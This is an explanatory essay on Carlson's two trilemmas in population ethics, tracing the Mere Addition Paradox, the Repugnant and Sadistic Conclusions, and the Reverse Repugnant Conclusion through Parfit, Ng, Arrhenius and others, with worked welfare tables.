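# Carlson's Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics

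## What is the first trilemma, and how did it grow out of Parfit's and Ng's work?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with the value of outcomes containing different numbers of people, or different people altogether. Its questions include whether a world with twice as many people, each somewhat worse off, would be better or worse than ours, and whether the existence of an extra happy person is good in itself. Gustaf Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), calls the British philosopher Derek Parfit the founding father of the subject. Much of the work since Parfit has shown that judgements which seem harmless individually contradict each other when combined.

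Carlson (1998), in *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics*, took up two of these contradictions. He called each a trilemma, meaning a choice between three unappealing alternatives. The first concerns lives that are worth living. Carlson traced it to a paradox of Parfit's and credited the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with first stating it explicitly. The second roughly mirrors the first, and as far as Carlson could tell, nobody had noticed it before. He tried to resolve both, and argued that one of the alternatives in the first is less unattractive than Parfit and others had claimed. He also suggested some features that a plausible theory should have, but left its details open.

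### Welfare, populations and rankings

A person's welfare, in this literature, is how good her whole life is for her. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, defines a life with neutral welfare as one that is no better or worse for the person than a life without any good or bad components. A life above that level has positive welfare and is worth living, while a life below it has negative welfare and is not. Theories of welfare disagree about where the neutral level is. A hedonist would count a life of a few happy days as worth living, but someone who thinks other things besides happiness also make a life good might not. Arrhenius doubts that this disagreement matters much. In the numbers below, zero is neutral welfare.

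A population is a finite set of lives, such as everyone who ever lives, the next generation, or the people a decision affects. A welfarist axiology ranks populations as better or worse only by the welfare of the people in them. The thought experiments hold justice, rights and promises equal between the populations, so Arrhenius argues that they are a problem for anyone who thinks welfare matters when all else is equal, including non-utilitarians.

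The basic relation in such a ranking is "at least as good as". X is better than Y if X is at least as good as Y and Y is not at least as good as X. The relation is transitive if it always carries over from one pair to the next, so that when X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, X must also be at least as good as Z. It is complete if, for any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other. Arrhenius builds both properties into his definition of a welfarist axiology, but an argument may need only one of them.

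### The Repugnant Conclusion

The simplest welfarist axiology is total utilitarianism, on which the population with the larger sum of welfare is better. On this view, enough additional lives with positive welfare can make up for any loss of quality. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of 1,000 billion. A population at level 2 exceeds this total if it has more than 500 billion members, and a population at level 0.01 does so if it has more than 100 trillion.

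In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Total utilitarianism had faced this problem long before then, and Arrhenius finds it in Henry Sidgwick's work of 1874. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) made the larger population vivid by imagining lives with no suffering and little good, only muzak and potatoes. He compared their total well-being to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that hold one drop each. No real planet could support such a population, but Parfit thought this a merely technical obstacle. If a principle implies that the crowded world would be best if it were possible, we can test the principle by imagining that it is possible.

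Ranking populations by average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit rejected this ranking too, partly because it implies that it could be best if everyone except the Norwegians stopped having children.

### From Parfit's paradox to Ng's inconsistency

Giving up total utilitarianism does not get rid of the problem. Parfit argues this with the Mere Addition Paradox, which he first published in 1982 and then presented at greater length in *Reasons and Persons*. He compares three ways the world might have been before anyone crossed the Atlantic. In A, only the Old World has inhabitants, and they all live very well. A+ has the same people at the same level, plus an equally large group in the Americas whose lives are well worth living, though less good. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at a level below A's but above the average of A+.

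Parfit expected most people to think that A+ is not worse than A. The extra lives are good, they harm nobody, and no injustice produced the inequality, since neither group knows that the other exists. He also expected them to think that B is better than A+, because the worse-off half gains more than the better-off half loses, and that B is worse than A. These beliefs are inconsistent, because if A+ is worse than B and B is worse than A, then A+ is worse than A.

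One objection is that the newcomers do harm the original group in the end, since that group is worse off once B comes about. Parfit answered by dropping the story of change and supposing that A+ is the actual world. One can then ask separately whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, and whether a change to B would be an improvement.

The paradox stops at B, where lives are still good, so it does not reach the Repugnant Conclusion. It also establishes only that B is not worse than A. Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, repeated that the argument could not show B to be better. To reach the Repugnant Conclusion, he needed a longer argument, the Second Paradox. It starts from a world, again called A+, in which even the worse-off half live extremely well. In the next world, Alpha, all of these people are better off, and a great many further groups exist at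 a lower level. A series of redistributions follows. In each one, the best-off group loses a little and an equally large group gains much more. After many rounds of expansion and levelling, everyone has a life barely worth living. Parfit claimed that every step is a change for the better. If so, transitivity implies that the final world is better than the first.

In *What should we do about future generations?*, Ng (1989) gave a much shorter argument. He replaced Parfit's verdicts on particular outcomes with two general principles, the Mere Addition Principle and one he named Non-Antiegalitarianism, and showed that together they lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit had hoped for a "Theory X" that would avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the paradox without absurd results elsewhere. Ng's argument showed that no theory could meet all the requirements he took Parfit to have set. Ng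 himself accepted the Repugnant Conclusion for impartial comparisons.

His example, which the blog post *No Theory X in Shining Armour* quotes at length, begins with a billion people who have a billion units of utility each. The second step adds a billion trillion people with one unit each. The third step leaves everyone with 1.01 units, which raises the total and removes the inequality.

The example also shows how much more Ng assumed than Parfit, a difference Arrhenius points out in his thesis *Future Generations* (2000). Parfit's added people had lives well worth living. Ng's principle covers every addition of positive welfare, however slight, and Parfit did not accept it in that general form. Arrhenius quotes a referee report in which Parfit wrote that most people have no trouble ranking A+ below A when the added lives are barely worth living. Ng's redistributive premise is also broader.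 In Parfit's move from A+ to B, two groups of equal size trade, and each gainer gains more than each loser loses. In Ng's example, a billion people fall from a billion units to 1.01 so that each of the others can rise by a hundredth of a unit. The total is higher, but someone could easily accept Parfit's trade and hesitate over Ng's. That hesitation is not a complete defence against the Repugnant Conclusion, since the Second Paradox reaches that conclusion through small losses and large gains.

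In 1991 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson formally proved a similar result from assumptions that Arrhenius describes as slightly stronger than Ng's. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson later put the point in terms of critical levels in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001). A population's critical level is the welfare an added person must have for the enlarged population to be exactly as good as the original. If no critical level is above zero, adding a life worth living always makes things better. Blackorby and colleagues report that any ranking with this feature implies the Repugnant Conclusion if it is also at least weakly averse to inequality and satisfies their basic axioms. They cite Carlson's paper for this result, alongside the 1991 proof and Parfit's work.

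### The three claims and the proof

The trilemma consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

- The Mere Addition Principle. In Carlson's formulation, which Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, quotes, the principle covers any case in which one "adds any number of people with positive welfare" to a population A and leaves the welfare of the A-people as it was. The new population, A+, is then "at least as good as" A.
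- Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. A perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare (and so with lower total welfare).
- The denial of the Repugnant Conclusion. There is at least one large population of excellent lives such that no population of lives barely worth living is better, however large it is.

Nebel illustrates the conflict with lives at levels 100, 1 and 2. Filling in the smallest round numbers that work gives these populations:

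| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100, 990 billion at 1 | 1,990 billion | 1.99 |
| Z | 1,000 billion at 2 | 2,000 billion | 2 |

The proof has three steps.

1. A+ is at least as good as A, by the Mere Addition Principle. The original ten billion people stay at 100, and everyone added has positive welfare.
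2. Z is better than A+, by Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. The two populations have the same size, Z is perfectly equal and A+ is not, and the average in Z is higher by 0.01.
3. Z is better than A, by transitivity.

Only step 3 uses transitivity, which directly implies that Z is at least as good as A. To show that Z is *better*, we must also rule out that A is at least as good as Z. If it were, then, since A+ is at least as good as A, A+ would be at least as good as Z, which contradicts step 2. The derivation does not assume completeness.

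Ng stated his egalitarian principle for cases in which the same individuals exist in both outcomes, but Arrhenius's wording, used here, has no such restriction. The proof works with either version, because Z can consist of the same people as A+.

So far this is one pair of populations, and the Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about every population of excellent lives. The argument generalises because nothing in it depends on the number 100. Let A have *n* people with average welfare *a*. Choose two levels barely above zero, a lower one *e* for the added people and a slightly higher one *z* for the final population. If *m* people join at level *e*, the average of A+ is (*na* + *me*)/(*n* + *m*), and this is below *z* whenever

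*m* > *n*(*a* − *z*)/(*z* − *e*).

In the example the right-hand side is 980 billion, so 990 billion newcomers are enough. Since *z* is greater than *e*, the right-hand side is always finite, so some *m* exceeds it however good the lives in A are. The reasoning assumes that populations can be as large as we like, that the barely-worth-living range contains more than one level of welfare, and that we can measure welfare well enough for averages to make sense.

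Any two of the three claims are compatible. Total utilitarianism satisfies the Mere Addition Principle and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism but implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking populations by average welfare satisfies Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it violates the Mere Addition Principle because it ranks A+, with an average of 1.99, far below A, with an average of 100. It is harder to find a theory that satisfies the Mere Addition Principle and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

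Arrhenius discusses a principle devised by the philosopher Theodore Sider that achieves it. The principle orders lives worth living from best to worst and multiplies their welfare by shrinking weights of 1 for the best life, *k* for the next, and *k*² for the one after, with *k* between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.9, a very large equal population has a value close to ten times its welfare level. A is then worth about 1,000, A+ very slightly more, and Z about 20. Mere addition never makes things worse, and no number of lives at level 2 can be worth as much as A. But A+ also ranks above Z, although Z is equal and has the higher average. Sider rejected the principle because of what it implies about distribution.

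### If the larger population is only "not worse"

Carlson's principle is that A+ is *at least as good as* A. Arrhenius formulates mere addition more cautiously, requiring only that the enlarged population be *not worse* than the original, which is also how Parfit put his own judgement. The two formulations are equivalent if every two populations are comparable. If some are not, A+ can be not worse than A without being at least as good, so the proof has to change.

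Suppose again that A is at least as good as Z. Z is better than A+, so by transitivity A is better than A+. But even the cautious principle rules out A+ being worse than A, so A is not at least as good as Z. A is therefore neither better than Z nor equally good, but this does not yet show that Z is better, because it may be that neither is at least as good as the other. The Repugnant Conclusion follows only once we add completeness, which rules out that possibility. Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, accordingly lists both full comparability and transitivity among the paradox's assumptions.

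We cannot avoid the extra assumption by treating "not worse than" as transitive, because it isn't. Parfit illustrates this with an example about careers, which Arrhenius repeats. Being a writer might not be worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor might not be worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being the less successful writer is worse than being the more successful one.

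In 1984, Parfit raised the possibility that A+ may be not worse than A without being at least as good. Nebel illustrates this by comparing Einstein and Bach. Neither was clearly the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, since finishing one more work would not have made Bach the greater genius. If A and A+ are related in this way, Carlson's version of the Mere Addition Principle is false, but the cautious version may still be true.

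Dropping completeness provides only limited relief, because the cautious principle and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism still imply that, for any population of excellent lives, some vast population of lives barely worth living is not worse. Nebel calls this kind of claim the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. Ng did not distinguish it from the Repugnant Conclusion. He hedged his own result as "better than or at least not worse than A" but still counted it as an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion.

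## Which claim in the first trilemma does Carlson reject, and at what cost?

Carlson kept Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, calling its rejection "a very unattractive option" in a passage that Arrhenius quotes in his thesis. He was more willing to give up the Mere Addition Principle. Arrhenius cites him among the philosophers who doubt that principle, and rejecting it is almost certainly the option that Carlson thought less unattractive than Parfit and others had claimed.

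Anyone who keeps Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and transitivity can reject the principle in two ways. Those who hold that A is at least as good as Z must rank A+ below A, and so accept that the 990 billion extra people make the world worse even though all their lives are worth living. Opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion who say only that Z is not better than A can leave A and A+ unranked.

It is not obvious how adding good lives could make an outcome worse. Rendall's *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons* considers two explanations. One is that the extra lives create inequality, but it seems pointless to prefer an equality that benefits nobody. The other is that they make the world less perfect, which Rendall likens to thinking that the *Mona Lisa* loses value when a provincial museum hangs a Norman Rockwell. Parfit, however, reported an intuition that supports Carlson, that it is easy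 to rank A+ below A when the added lives are barely worth living.

Carlson described the general problem as finding a theory that "strikes the right balance between quality and quantity", though he withdrew this description for cases where all the lives have negative welfare. Arrhenius objects to this framing, at least if quality means average welfare and quantity means total welfare. For example, suppose that 200 billion people exist at level −10, and that we can add either 10 billion excellent lives at 100 or 4,000 billion drab lives at 1. Adding the drab lives gives both a higher total (2,000 billion rather than −1,000 billion) and a higher average (about 0.5 rather than −4.8), so any weighting of the two measures favours them. But people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion would presumably want to add the excellent lives. Carlson's theory would therefore need something more than a compromise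 between averages and totals.

### Ranking A+ below A

Critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson introduced in 1984, takes the first way. It subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare and adds up the results. A life between zero and the critical level is good for the person living it but lowers the value of the population. The table applies this to the three populations from the proof. With a critical level of zero, the theory is total utilitarianism.

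| Population | Value at critical level 0 | Value at critical level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 950 billion |
| A+: 10 billion at 100, 990 billion at 1 | 1,990 billion | −3,010 billion |
| Z: 1,000 billion at 2 | 2,000 billion | −3,000 billion |

At a critical level of 5, A is best and A+ is worst. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and it satisfies Non-Anti-Egalitarianism because A+ and Z have the same number of people and so the same total deduction.

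But it has an odd consequence for people below the critical level. Ten people at level 1 have a value of −40, and a hundred people at level 3 have a value of −200. The theory ranks the hundred lower, although they are all equally well off and each is better off than anyone in the smaller group. Arrhenius gives the example of childless people who would be happier if they had children, and whose children would be better off than they are now. According to the theory, having the children could still make the outcome worse.

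### Leaving A and A+ unranked

The second way is Parfit's suggestion that A+ is neither worse than A nor at least as good as A. Critical-band utilitarianism develops this into a theory by using a range of critical levels instead of a single one. One population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great at every level in the range. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed the range, and Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz later worked on the idea.

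Nebel uses a range from 0 to 5, so the two columns of the table give the values at its ends. A+ has a higher value than A at 0 and a much lower value at 5, so neither is at least as good as the other. The same is true of A and Z. But Z's value is 10 billion higher than A+'s at every level, so Z is better than A+. The theory therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, satisfies Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and never implies that adding good lives makes an outcome worse.

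The drawback is that it does not rank A above Z either. Starting the range at 3 would give that ranking, because lives at level 2 would then always count against a population. But Nebel points out that A+ would then be worse than a population of the A-people plus another ten billion people at −1. Starting at 0 avoids this, but Arrhenius observes that for any number of hellish lives, there is some larger number of lives worth living that the theory cannot rank above them.

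John Broome objected that nothing explains why such populations should be unrankable, and Nebel agrees. When neither of two options is better, it is usually because they realise different values. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, for example, was torn between fighting in the war for honour and caring for his mother out of love. A+, however, just has more of the same value that A has. A defender could reply that each critical level is a respect in which populations can be better or worse. Nebel thinks this is like counting one pundit's approval as a way of being a better president.

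Arrhenius also wants a reason that has to do with welfare. He allows that some pairs of lives may be impossible to compare, but thinks it would be bizarre if excellent lives could not be compared with lives barely worth living.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

Ranking A+ below A has another unwelcome consequence, which Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare. Suppose that adding a group of people with positive welfare makes a population worse by some definite amount. Adding one person whose life falls just short of being worth living presumably makes only a small difference. If this difference is smaller than the loss from adding the group, it is better to add the one person. For example, at a critical level of 5, one person at −1 lowers the value of a population by 6, while two people at 1 lower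 it by 8.

Ng's Theory X' has the same implication, though it has no critical level. Ng suggested that it might be the theory Parfit was looking for if Parfit dropped the Mere Addition Principle. The theory multiplies average welfare by a dampened population size,

*f*(*n*) = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹, with *k* between 0 and 1.

If *k* is 0.9, the first person adds 1 to the dampened size, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81, and the sum never reaches 10 however many people there are. Theory X' therefore behaves much like total utilitarianism when the population is small and like a ranking by average welfare when it is very large. Arrhenius starts with one person at 100 and considers two possible additions:

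| Population | Dampened size | Average welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| The same person and two at +1 | 2.71 | 34 | 92.14 |
| The same person and one at −1 | 1.9 | 49.5 | 94.05 |

Both additions lower the value, but the two good lives lower it more because they reduce the average so much.

Ng granted that his theory violates the Mere Addition Principle, but thought that a *k* close to 1 would preserve the principle in the more compelling cases. Arrhenius replied that even if *k* is 0.99, adding a billion people to an existing billion makes things worse when the newcomers are 75 percent as well off. In large populations, Theory X' also favours adding much worse lives than the one in the table, even over adding a larger number of very good lives. With *k* at 0.9, a billion people at 100 have a value of 1,000. Adding another billion at 90 reduces this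 to 950, but adding a million people at −100 instead reduces it only to about 998.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2022) shows that the problem extends well beyond these two theories. It studies a broad class of rankings that includes total, average and critical-level utilitarianism as well as Theory X'. Each ranking evaluates a population whose members are equally well off by taking the difference between their welfare level and a fixed reference level, then multiplying it by a factor that never decreases as the population grows. The paper adds the condition that inequality within an existing group eventually becomes negligible as the population around it grows. Any ranking in the class that meets this condition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Sider's principle belongs to the class and avoids both conclusions,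 but it fails the added condition because a few excellent lives keep their full weight however many worse-off people are added.

Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, give conditions, which they consider weak and uncontroversial, under which the two requirements are equivalent. A theory must be fairly extreme to meet one requirement but not the other. Maximin, which ranks populations by the welfare of their worst-off member, violates the Mere Addition Principle but avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, since it always ranks adding a bad life as worse than adding good ones. But it also implies that the slightest gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to everybody else.

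### Carlson's defence and Arrhenius's reply

Carlson doubted that the Sadistic Conclusion is unacceptable. In a passage that Arrhenius quotes, he compared two ways of enlarging A. Adding the Z-people produces an enormous population in which the vast majority have lives barely worth living. Adding a single person just below the neutral level leaves almost everyone with an excellent life and nobody very unhappy. Carlson thought it "does not seem unreasonable" to rank the first population below the second. He also found the conclusion less repulsive when taken strictly as a claim about which outcome is better, not about what anyone ought to do.

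If Carlson is right about this case and an extra bad life makes a population worse, then adding the Z-people to A also makes it worse. His defence therefore fits Parfit's incomplete ranking less well than it fits the view that A+ is worse than A.

Arrhenius suspects the example works because we tend to think lives barely worth living are bad for the people who live them, when by definition such lives are good for those people. He still finds it counterintuitive that more unhappy lives could be better than more happy ones. But he concedes that Carlson may have given us reason to distrust intuitions about such general claims.

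The suspicion is a reasonable objection to Carlson's defence, but if we misjudge lives barely worth living, we may also be wrong to think that A+ is worse than A, or that Z is worse than A. Someone who trusts those judgements has a fairly good case for the mild version of the Sadistic Conclusion, because A with one slightly bad life added is nearly as good as A and could easily be better than A+.

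The extreme versions are harder to defend. At a critical level of 5, a million people at −100 have a value of −105 million, and thirty million people at level 1 have a value of −120 million. Critical-level utilitarianism thus ranks a world of slightly good lives below a world of torment. The general claim, which Arrhenius calls the Very Sadistic Conclusion, is that for any population of lives with negative welfare, some population of lives with positive welfare is worse. Carlson's example cannot make this easier to accept, because it depends on there being no great unhappiness. He would need a theory that allows his example without ranking slightly good lives below torment, and neither critical-level utilitarianism nor Theory X' does that.

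### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Huemer (*In Defence of Repugnance*, 2008) thinks philosophers should stop trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He finds it much more plausible than the extreme version of the Sadistic Conclusion, and his argument for it challenges Carlson more strongly than the original proof does.

Huemer starts with a world, A, of a million people at welfare level 100. In his version of A+, these people rise to 101 and another 99 million exist at level 1. In Z, all hundred million are at level 3. The step from A to A+ is no longer a mere addition, since everyone who already existed benefits. He argues that A+ is better than A using a principle he calls Modal Pareto: if everyone who would exist in either of two worlds would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest, the first is better. The original people prefer A+ because they gain a unit of welfare,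 and the newcomers prefer it because they would rather have a life worth living than none.

Both ways of rejecting the Mere Addition Principle look worse here. With a critical level of 5, the change from A to A+ lowers the value from 95 million to −300 million, even though it benefits everyone in A and harms nobody. Critical-band utilitarianism with a range from 0 to 5 implies that A+ is neither better nor worse than A.

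Some philosophers deny that we should count the interests of people who exist in only one of the two worlds. Huemer answers that the original people are better off in A+, so A+ is better whether or not we count the added people. This is a good answer to those philosophers, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the value of a population can depend on more than what its members would want for themselves, as Carlson must if he ranks A+ below A.

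Huemer also argues that we should distrust the intuition that A is better than Z. We may be asking ourselves which world we would rather live in, which ignores how many people live in each. We also cannot properly imagine very large populations, and we underestimate how small quantities add up. Most people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be less than a hundred feet thick after being folded in half fifty times, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. Finally, we can easily mistake a life at level 2 for one at −1. These are good reasons for caution, but the Very Sadistic Conclusion also involves huge numbers of lives close to neutral, so anyone who accepts them should be somewhat less sure about that conclusion too.

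Torbjörn Tännsjö, a hedonistic utilitarian, defends the Repugnant Conclusion differently. He thinks that even people with comfortable lives are seldom far above the level at which life is worth living. If so, Z might be a world of lives much like our own. Arrhenius replies that this would show that the present world is worse than we thought, but would not settle how a population of truly excellent lives compares with Z. Tännsjö's defence also doesn't help with very short lives, since his theory implies that for any population as well off as people in rich countries, a large enough population whose members each live for one minute of slight happiness is better.

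Another argument for accepting the conclusion is that its opponents do not escape it. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue that the usual formal definitions leave out cases that include people the choice does not affect, and that many theories imply equally repugnant results once we include these cases. In the earlier example with 200 billion bad lives in the background, for instance, even ranking by average welfare favours the drab lives over the excellent ones.

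Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, raise a related objection to theories such as Theory X'. They assume that such a theory accepts some very weak instances of mere addition, and they add plausible assumptions about how many people there are across all of time and how well off they are. They find that the theory then has implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejected total utilitarianism because of the Repugnant Conclusion. Both results weaken the motive for accepting the drawbacks of Carlson's choice, though they do not make Z any more appealing in a direct comparison with A.

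### Limiting what small gains can outweigh

The remaining option is to challenge the step from A+ to Z. The philosopher James Griffin suggested that enough of one good can outrank any amount of another, which he called the "suspension of addition". Fifty years with deep relationships, some accomplishment and an appreciation of beauty might be better than any number of years barely worth living, and something similar might hold between populations.

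As Arrhenius interprets him, Griffin holds that we cannot measure excellent lives and barely worthwhile ones on a common scale that gives averages any meaning. He does not claim that A+ is better than Z despite having a lower average. In that case, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism does not apply to A+ and Z, and one can keep the Mere Addition Principle without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

Arrhenius regards this as a legitimate move but thinks a weaker egalitarian principle defeats it. According to his Inequality Aversion Condition, for any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest, there is some larger number of people at the lowest such that putting everyone at the middle level would be at least as good. This requires only that we can order lives from better to worse, so it applies even if average welfare is meaningless. Together with mere addition, it again implies that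 some population of barely worthwhile lives is at least as good as A.

One might reject the new condition because the gains can be trivial. Suppose the only difference between the two lower levels is a mildly painful pinprick on a fifth birthday. It is hard to see why sparing a vast number of people one pinprick each should make up for the loss of every excellent life. Arrhenius answers that some gains matter a great deal even though they leave people with very low welfare over a whole life. An example is a medicine that gives another two years to children who would otherwise die of a painless disease before the age of ten.

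He adds that, much as in Parfit's Second Paradox, we can get from A+ to Z by steps that each make one of the best-off people slightly worse off and a number of the worst-off better off. To block the sequence, an opponent must either give up transitivity or find a step at which no number of gains for the worst-off could make up for a slight loss to one of the best-off.

Rendall gives up transitivity. He uses Griffin's idea but keeps mere addition and the egalitarian step. In his example, everyone in world J has a clearly satisfactory life, J+ adds people whose lives are poor but worth living, and K gives everyone in J+ the same level of welfare, slightly below that in J. He thinks we can reasonably prefer one life in J to any number of lives in K, and concludes that J is better than K. But J+ contains both privileged and poor people, and the poor would gain from a move to K, so we can no longer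 set their gains aside.

Rendall illustrates this with opera and beer. If every Italian preferred a single opera to any amount of beer, a government choosing between the two should buy everyone an opera ticket. But it should not take away everyone's beer money so that one more person can attend. On his view, then, J+ is at least as good as J, K is better than J+, and J is better than K.

Huemer defends transitivity with the familiar argument that someone whose preferences followed Rendall's ranking could be exploited. She would pay a little to exchange J+ for K and a little more to exchange K for J. She would then have no reason to refuse J+ in return for J, and would be back where she started with less money. Rendall himself finds intransitivity deeply paradoxical and says he has explained the Mere Addition Paradox without truly solving it.

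## What is the second trilemma, about lives that are not worth living?

Total utilitarianism treats suffering as negative happiness, so it implies a counterpart of the Repugnant Conclusion for lives that are not worth living. In *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, Mulgan (2002) compares A-minus, a world where ten billion people live in excruciating agony, with Z-minus, a world where a vast number of people have lives that are almost worth living. If Z-minus's population is large enough, total utilitarianism ranks it below A-minus. Mulgan finds this at least as repugnant as Parfit's original conclusion.

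The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is the general claim that for any population with terrible lives, some much larger population with lives just short of being worth living is worse. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, credits the name to both Carlson and Mulgan. Arrhenius uses "Reversed Repugnant Conclusion" for a different claim, that any population with very high welfare would be worse than a single person who is slightly better off. Average utilitarianism implies Arrhenius's claim but not the one about terrible lives.

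Carlson described the second trilemma as "a kind of mirror image of the first". One of its three claims is presumably that the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is false. The version below is a reconstruction that reverses the signs in the first trilemma, so Carlson's own statement may differ.

- The Negative Mere Addition Principle. Adding people with negative welfare, without affecting anyone else, makes a population worse.
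- The mirrored principle. A perfectly equal population is worse than an unequal one of the same size with higher average welfare.
- The denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. There is at least one population of terrible lives such that no population of lives just short of worth living is worse, however large it is.

The numbers from the first trilemma show the conflict once they have minus signs. "Mixed" is the counterpart of A+.

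| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-minus | 10 billion at −100 | −1,000 billion | −100 |
| Mixed | 10 billion at −100, 990 billion at −1 | −1,990 billion | −1.99 |
| Z-minus | 1,000 billion at −2 | −2,000 billion | −2 |

Mixed is worse than A-minus by the Negative Mere Addition Principle, since it contains everyone in A-minus plus 990 billion people with bad lives. Z-minus is worse than Mixed by the mirrored principle, since welfare in Z-minus is equal and the average is 0.01 lower. By transitivity, Z-minus is worse than A-minus. The proof does not need completeness, and it would still work if the first principle said only that A-minus is at least as good as Mixed. If the principle said only that Mixed is not better, the two might be unranked, and the proof would also need completeness. The earlier formula for the number of newcomers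 also applies here, so the argument works for lives as terrible as we like.

Total utilitarianism implies the first two claims and therefore the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Average utilitarianism satisfies the mirrored principle and ranks Z-minus far above A-minus. But it also ranks Mixed above A-minus, which violates the Negative Mere Addition Principle.

### Why ordinary Non-Anti-Egalitarianism is not enough

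The first trilemma's egalitarian principle, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, does not apply in the second. Under that principle, an equal population is better if its average is higher, but Z-minus has a lower average than Mixed.

Choosing different populations would not help, because a ranking can satisfy Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and the Negative Mere Addition Principle and still avoid the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. One such ranking is a version of leximin, which compares the worst-off people in two populations, then the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. Arrhenius notes that leximin, as usually stated, is unclear about how to compare populations of different sizes. We can resolve this by counting each absent person as having neutral welfare.

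Adding someone with a bad life then replaces a zero with a negative number, which makes the population worse. In any unequal population, the worst-off person is below the average, so an equal population with a higher average is always better. A population at −2 is better than one at −100, whatever their sizes. In the example, Z-minus ranks first, A-minus second and Mixed last.

This theory is hardly plausible. Arrhenius objects that leximin ranks a world where everyone suffers terrible pain above one where a single person suffers slightly more and a very large number of others are blissful. But the ranking only has to be consistent to show that the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion needs a further premise. It also shows that the two trilemmas are separable, since it implies the original Repugnant Conclusion but not the reverse one. Leximin ranks a vast population at level 2 above a smaller population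 of excellent lives, because everyone in the first is above zero, while the people missing from the second count as zero.

### Do the two trilemmas deserve parallel answers?

In the first trilemma, Carlson kept Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and was willing to give up the Mere Addition Principle. Keeping the mirrored version of Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and giving up the Negative Mere Addition Principle would be the parallel answer here, but it is much less attractive. Someone might understandably think that adding a great many drab lives makes a world of excellent lives worse, but it is hard to see how adding more suffering could improve a world of suffering. Arrhenius calls the Negative Mere Addition Principle uncontroversial, and Mogensen calls it extremely plausible.

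Theories that violate it have strange results. Ng's Theory X', which multiplies average welfare by a dampened population size, assigns a value of −100 to a population of one person with welfare −100. If *k* is 0.9, adding a second person at −1 raises this value to about −96. Ng saw no reason to weigh negative welfare differently from positive welfare. Parfit rejected average utilitarianism partly because of a similar case, in which sadistic tyrants make nearly everyone's life much worse than nothing. If any new children would suffer slightly less than their parents, average utilitarianism favours having them.

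Cases like these suggest a reason for Carlson to stop describing the problem as a balance between quality and quantity when all the lives have negative welfare. If quality means average welfare, giving it weight can imply that adding people who suffer is an improvement, as long as they suffer less than average. Mogensen cites Carlson's paper among those that use the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion as an objection to total or critical-level utilitarianism. Neither point shows which of the three claims Carlson gave up.

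The mirrored principle is easier to doubt than Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, because reversing the signs turns the best-off people into the worst-off. In the first trilemma, the move from A+ to Z made the best-off people worse off, benefited everyone else and raised total welfare. The move from Mixed to Z-minus raises ten billion people from agony at −100 to −2, while 990 billion others each fall from −1 to −2. Total welfare drops by only half a percent. Anyone who gives some priority to the worst-off is likely to think this a clear improvement, and can still accept Non-Anti-Egalitarianism.

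Rejecting the mirrored principle is not enough to avoid the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, though. Suppose that the badness of a life is the square of its distance below zero, so that a life at −100 is 2,500 times as bad as one at −2. A-minus then has a badness of 100,000 billion, Mixed has slightly more, and Z-minus has only 4,000 billion. The mirrored principle is false on this view, yet Z-minus is again worse than A-minus if it grows to more than 25,000 billion people. To avoid the conclusion, we need to say that the badness of mild suffering has a limit, or that no amount of it is as bad as agony.

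Sider's principle limits how bad Z-minus can be, because it applies its shrinking weights to bad lives too, starting with the worst. With *k* at 0.9, A-minus has a value of about −1,000 and Z-minus about −20, and Z-minus could never fall below −20 however large it became. Sider disliked the principle because its weights favour the best-off when lives are worth living. That objection doesn't apply to bad lives, where the same weights favour the worst-off.

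Arrhenius gives another example, in which a hundred people already have hellish lives, at level −100. Adding any number of people at that level would lower the total value by less than 0.03, while adding the first person at level 1 would raise it by 1. The principle therefore implies that it would be an improvement to add that one mildly happy person together with a million more people with hellish lives.

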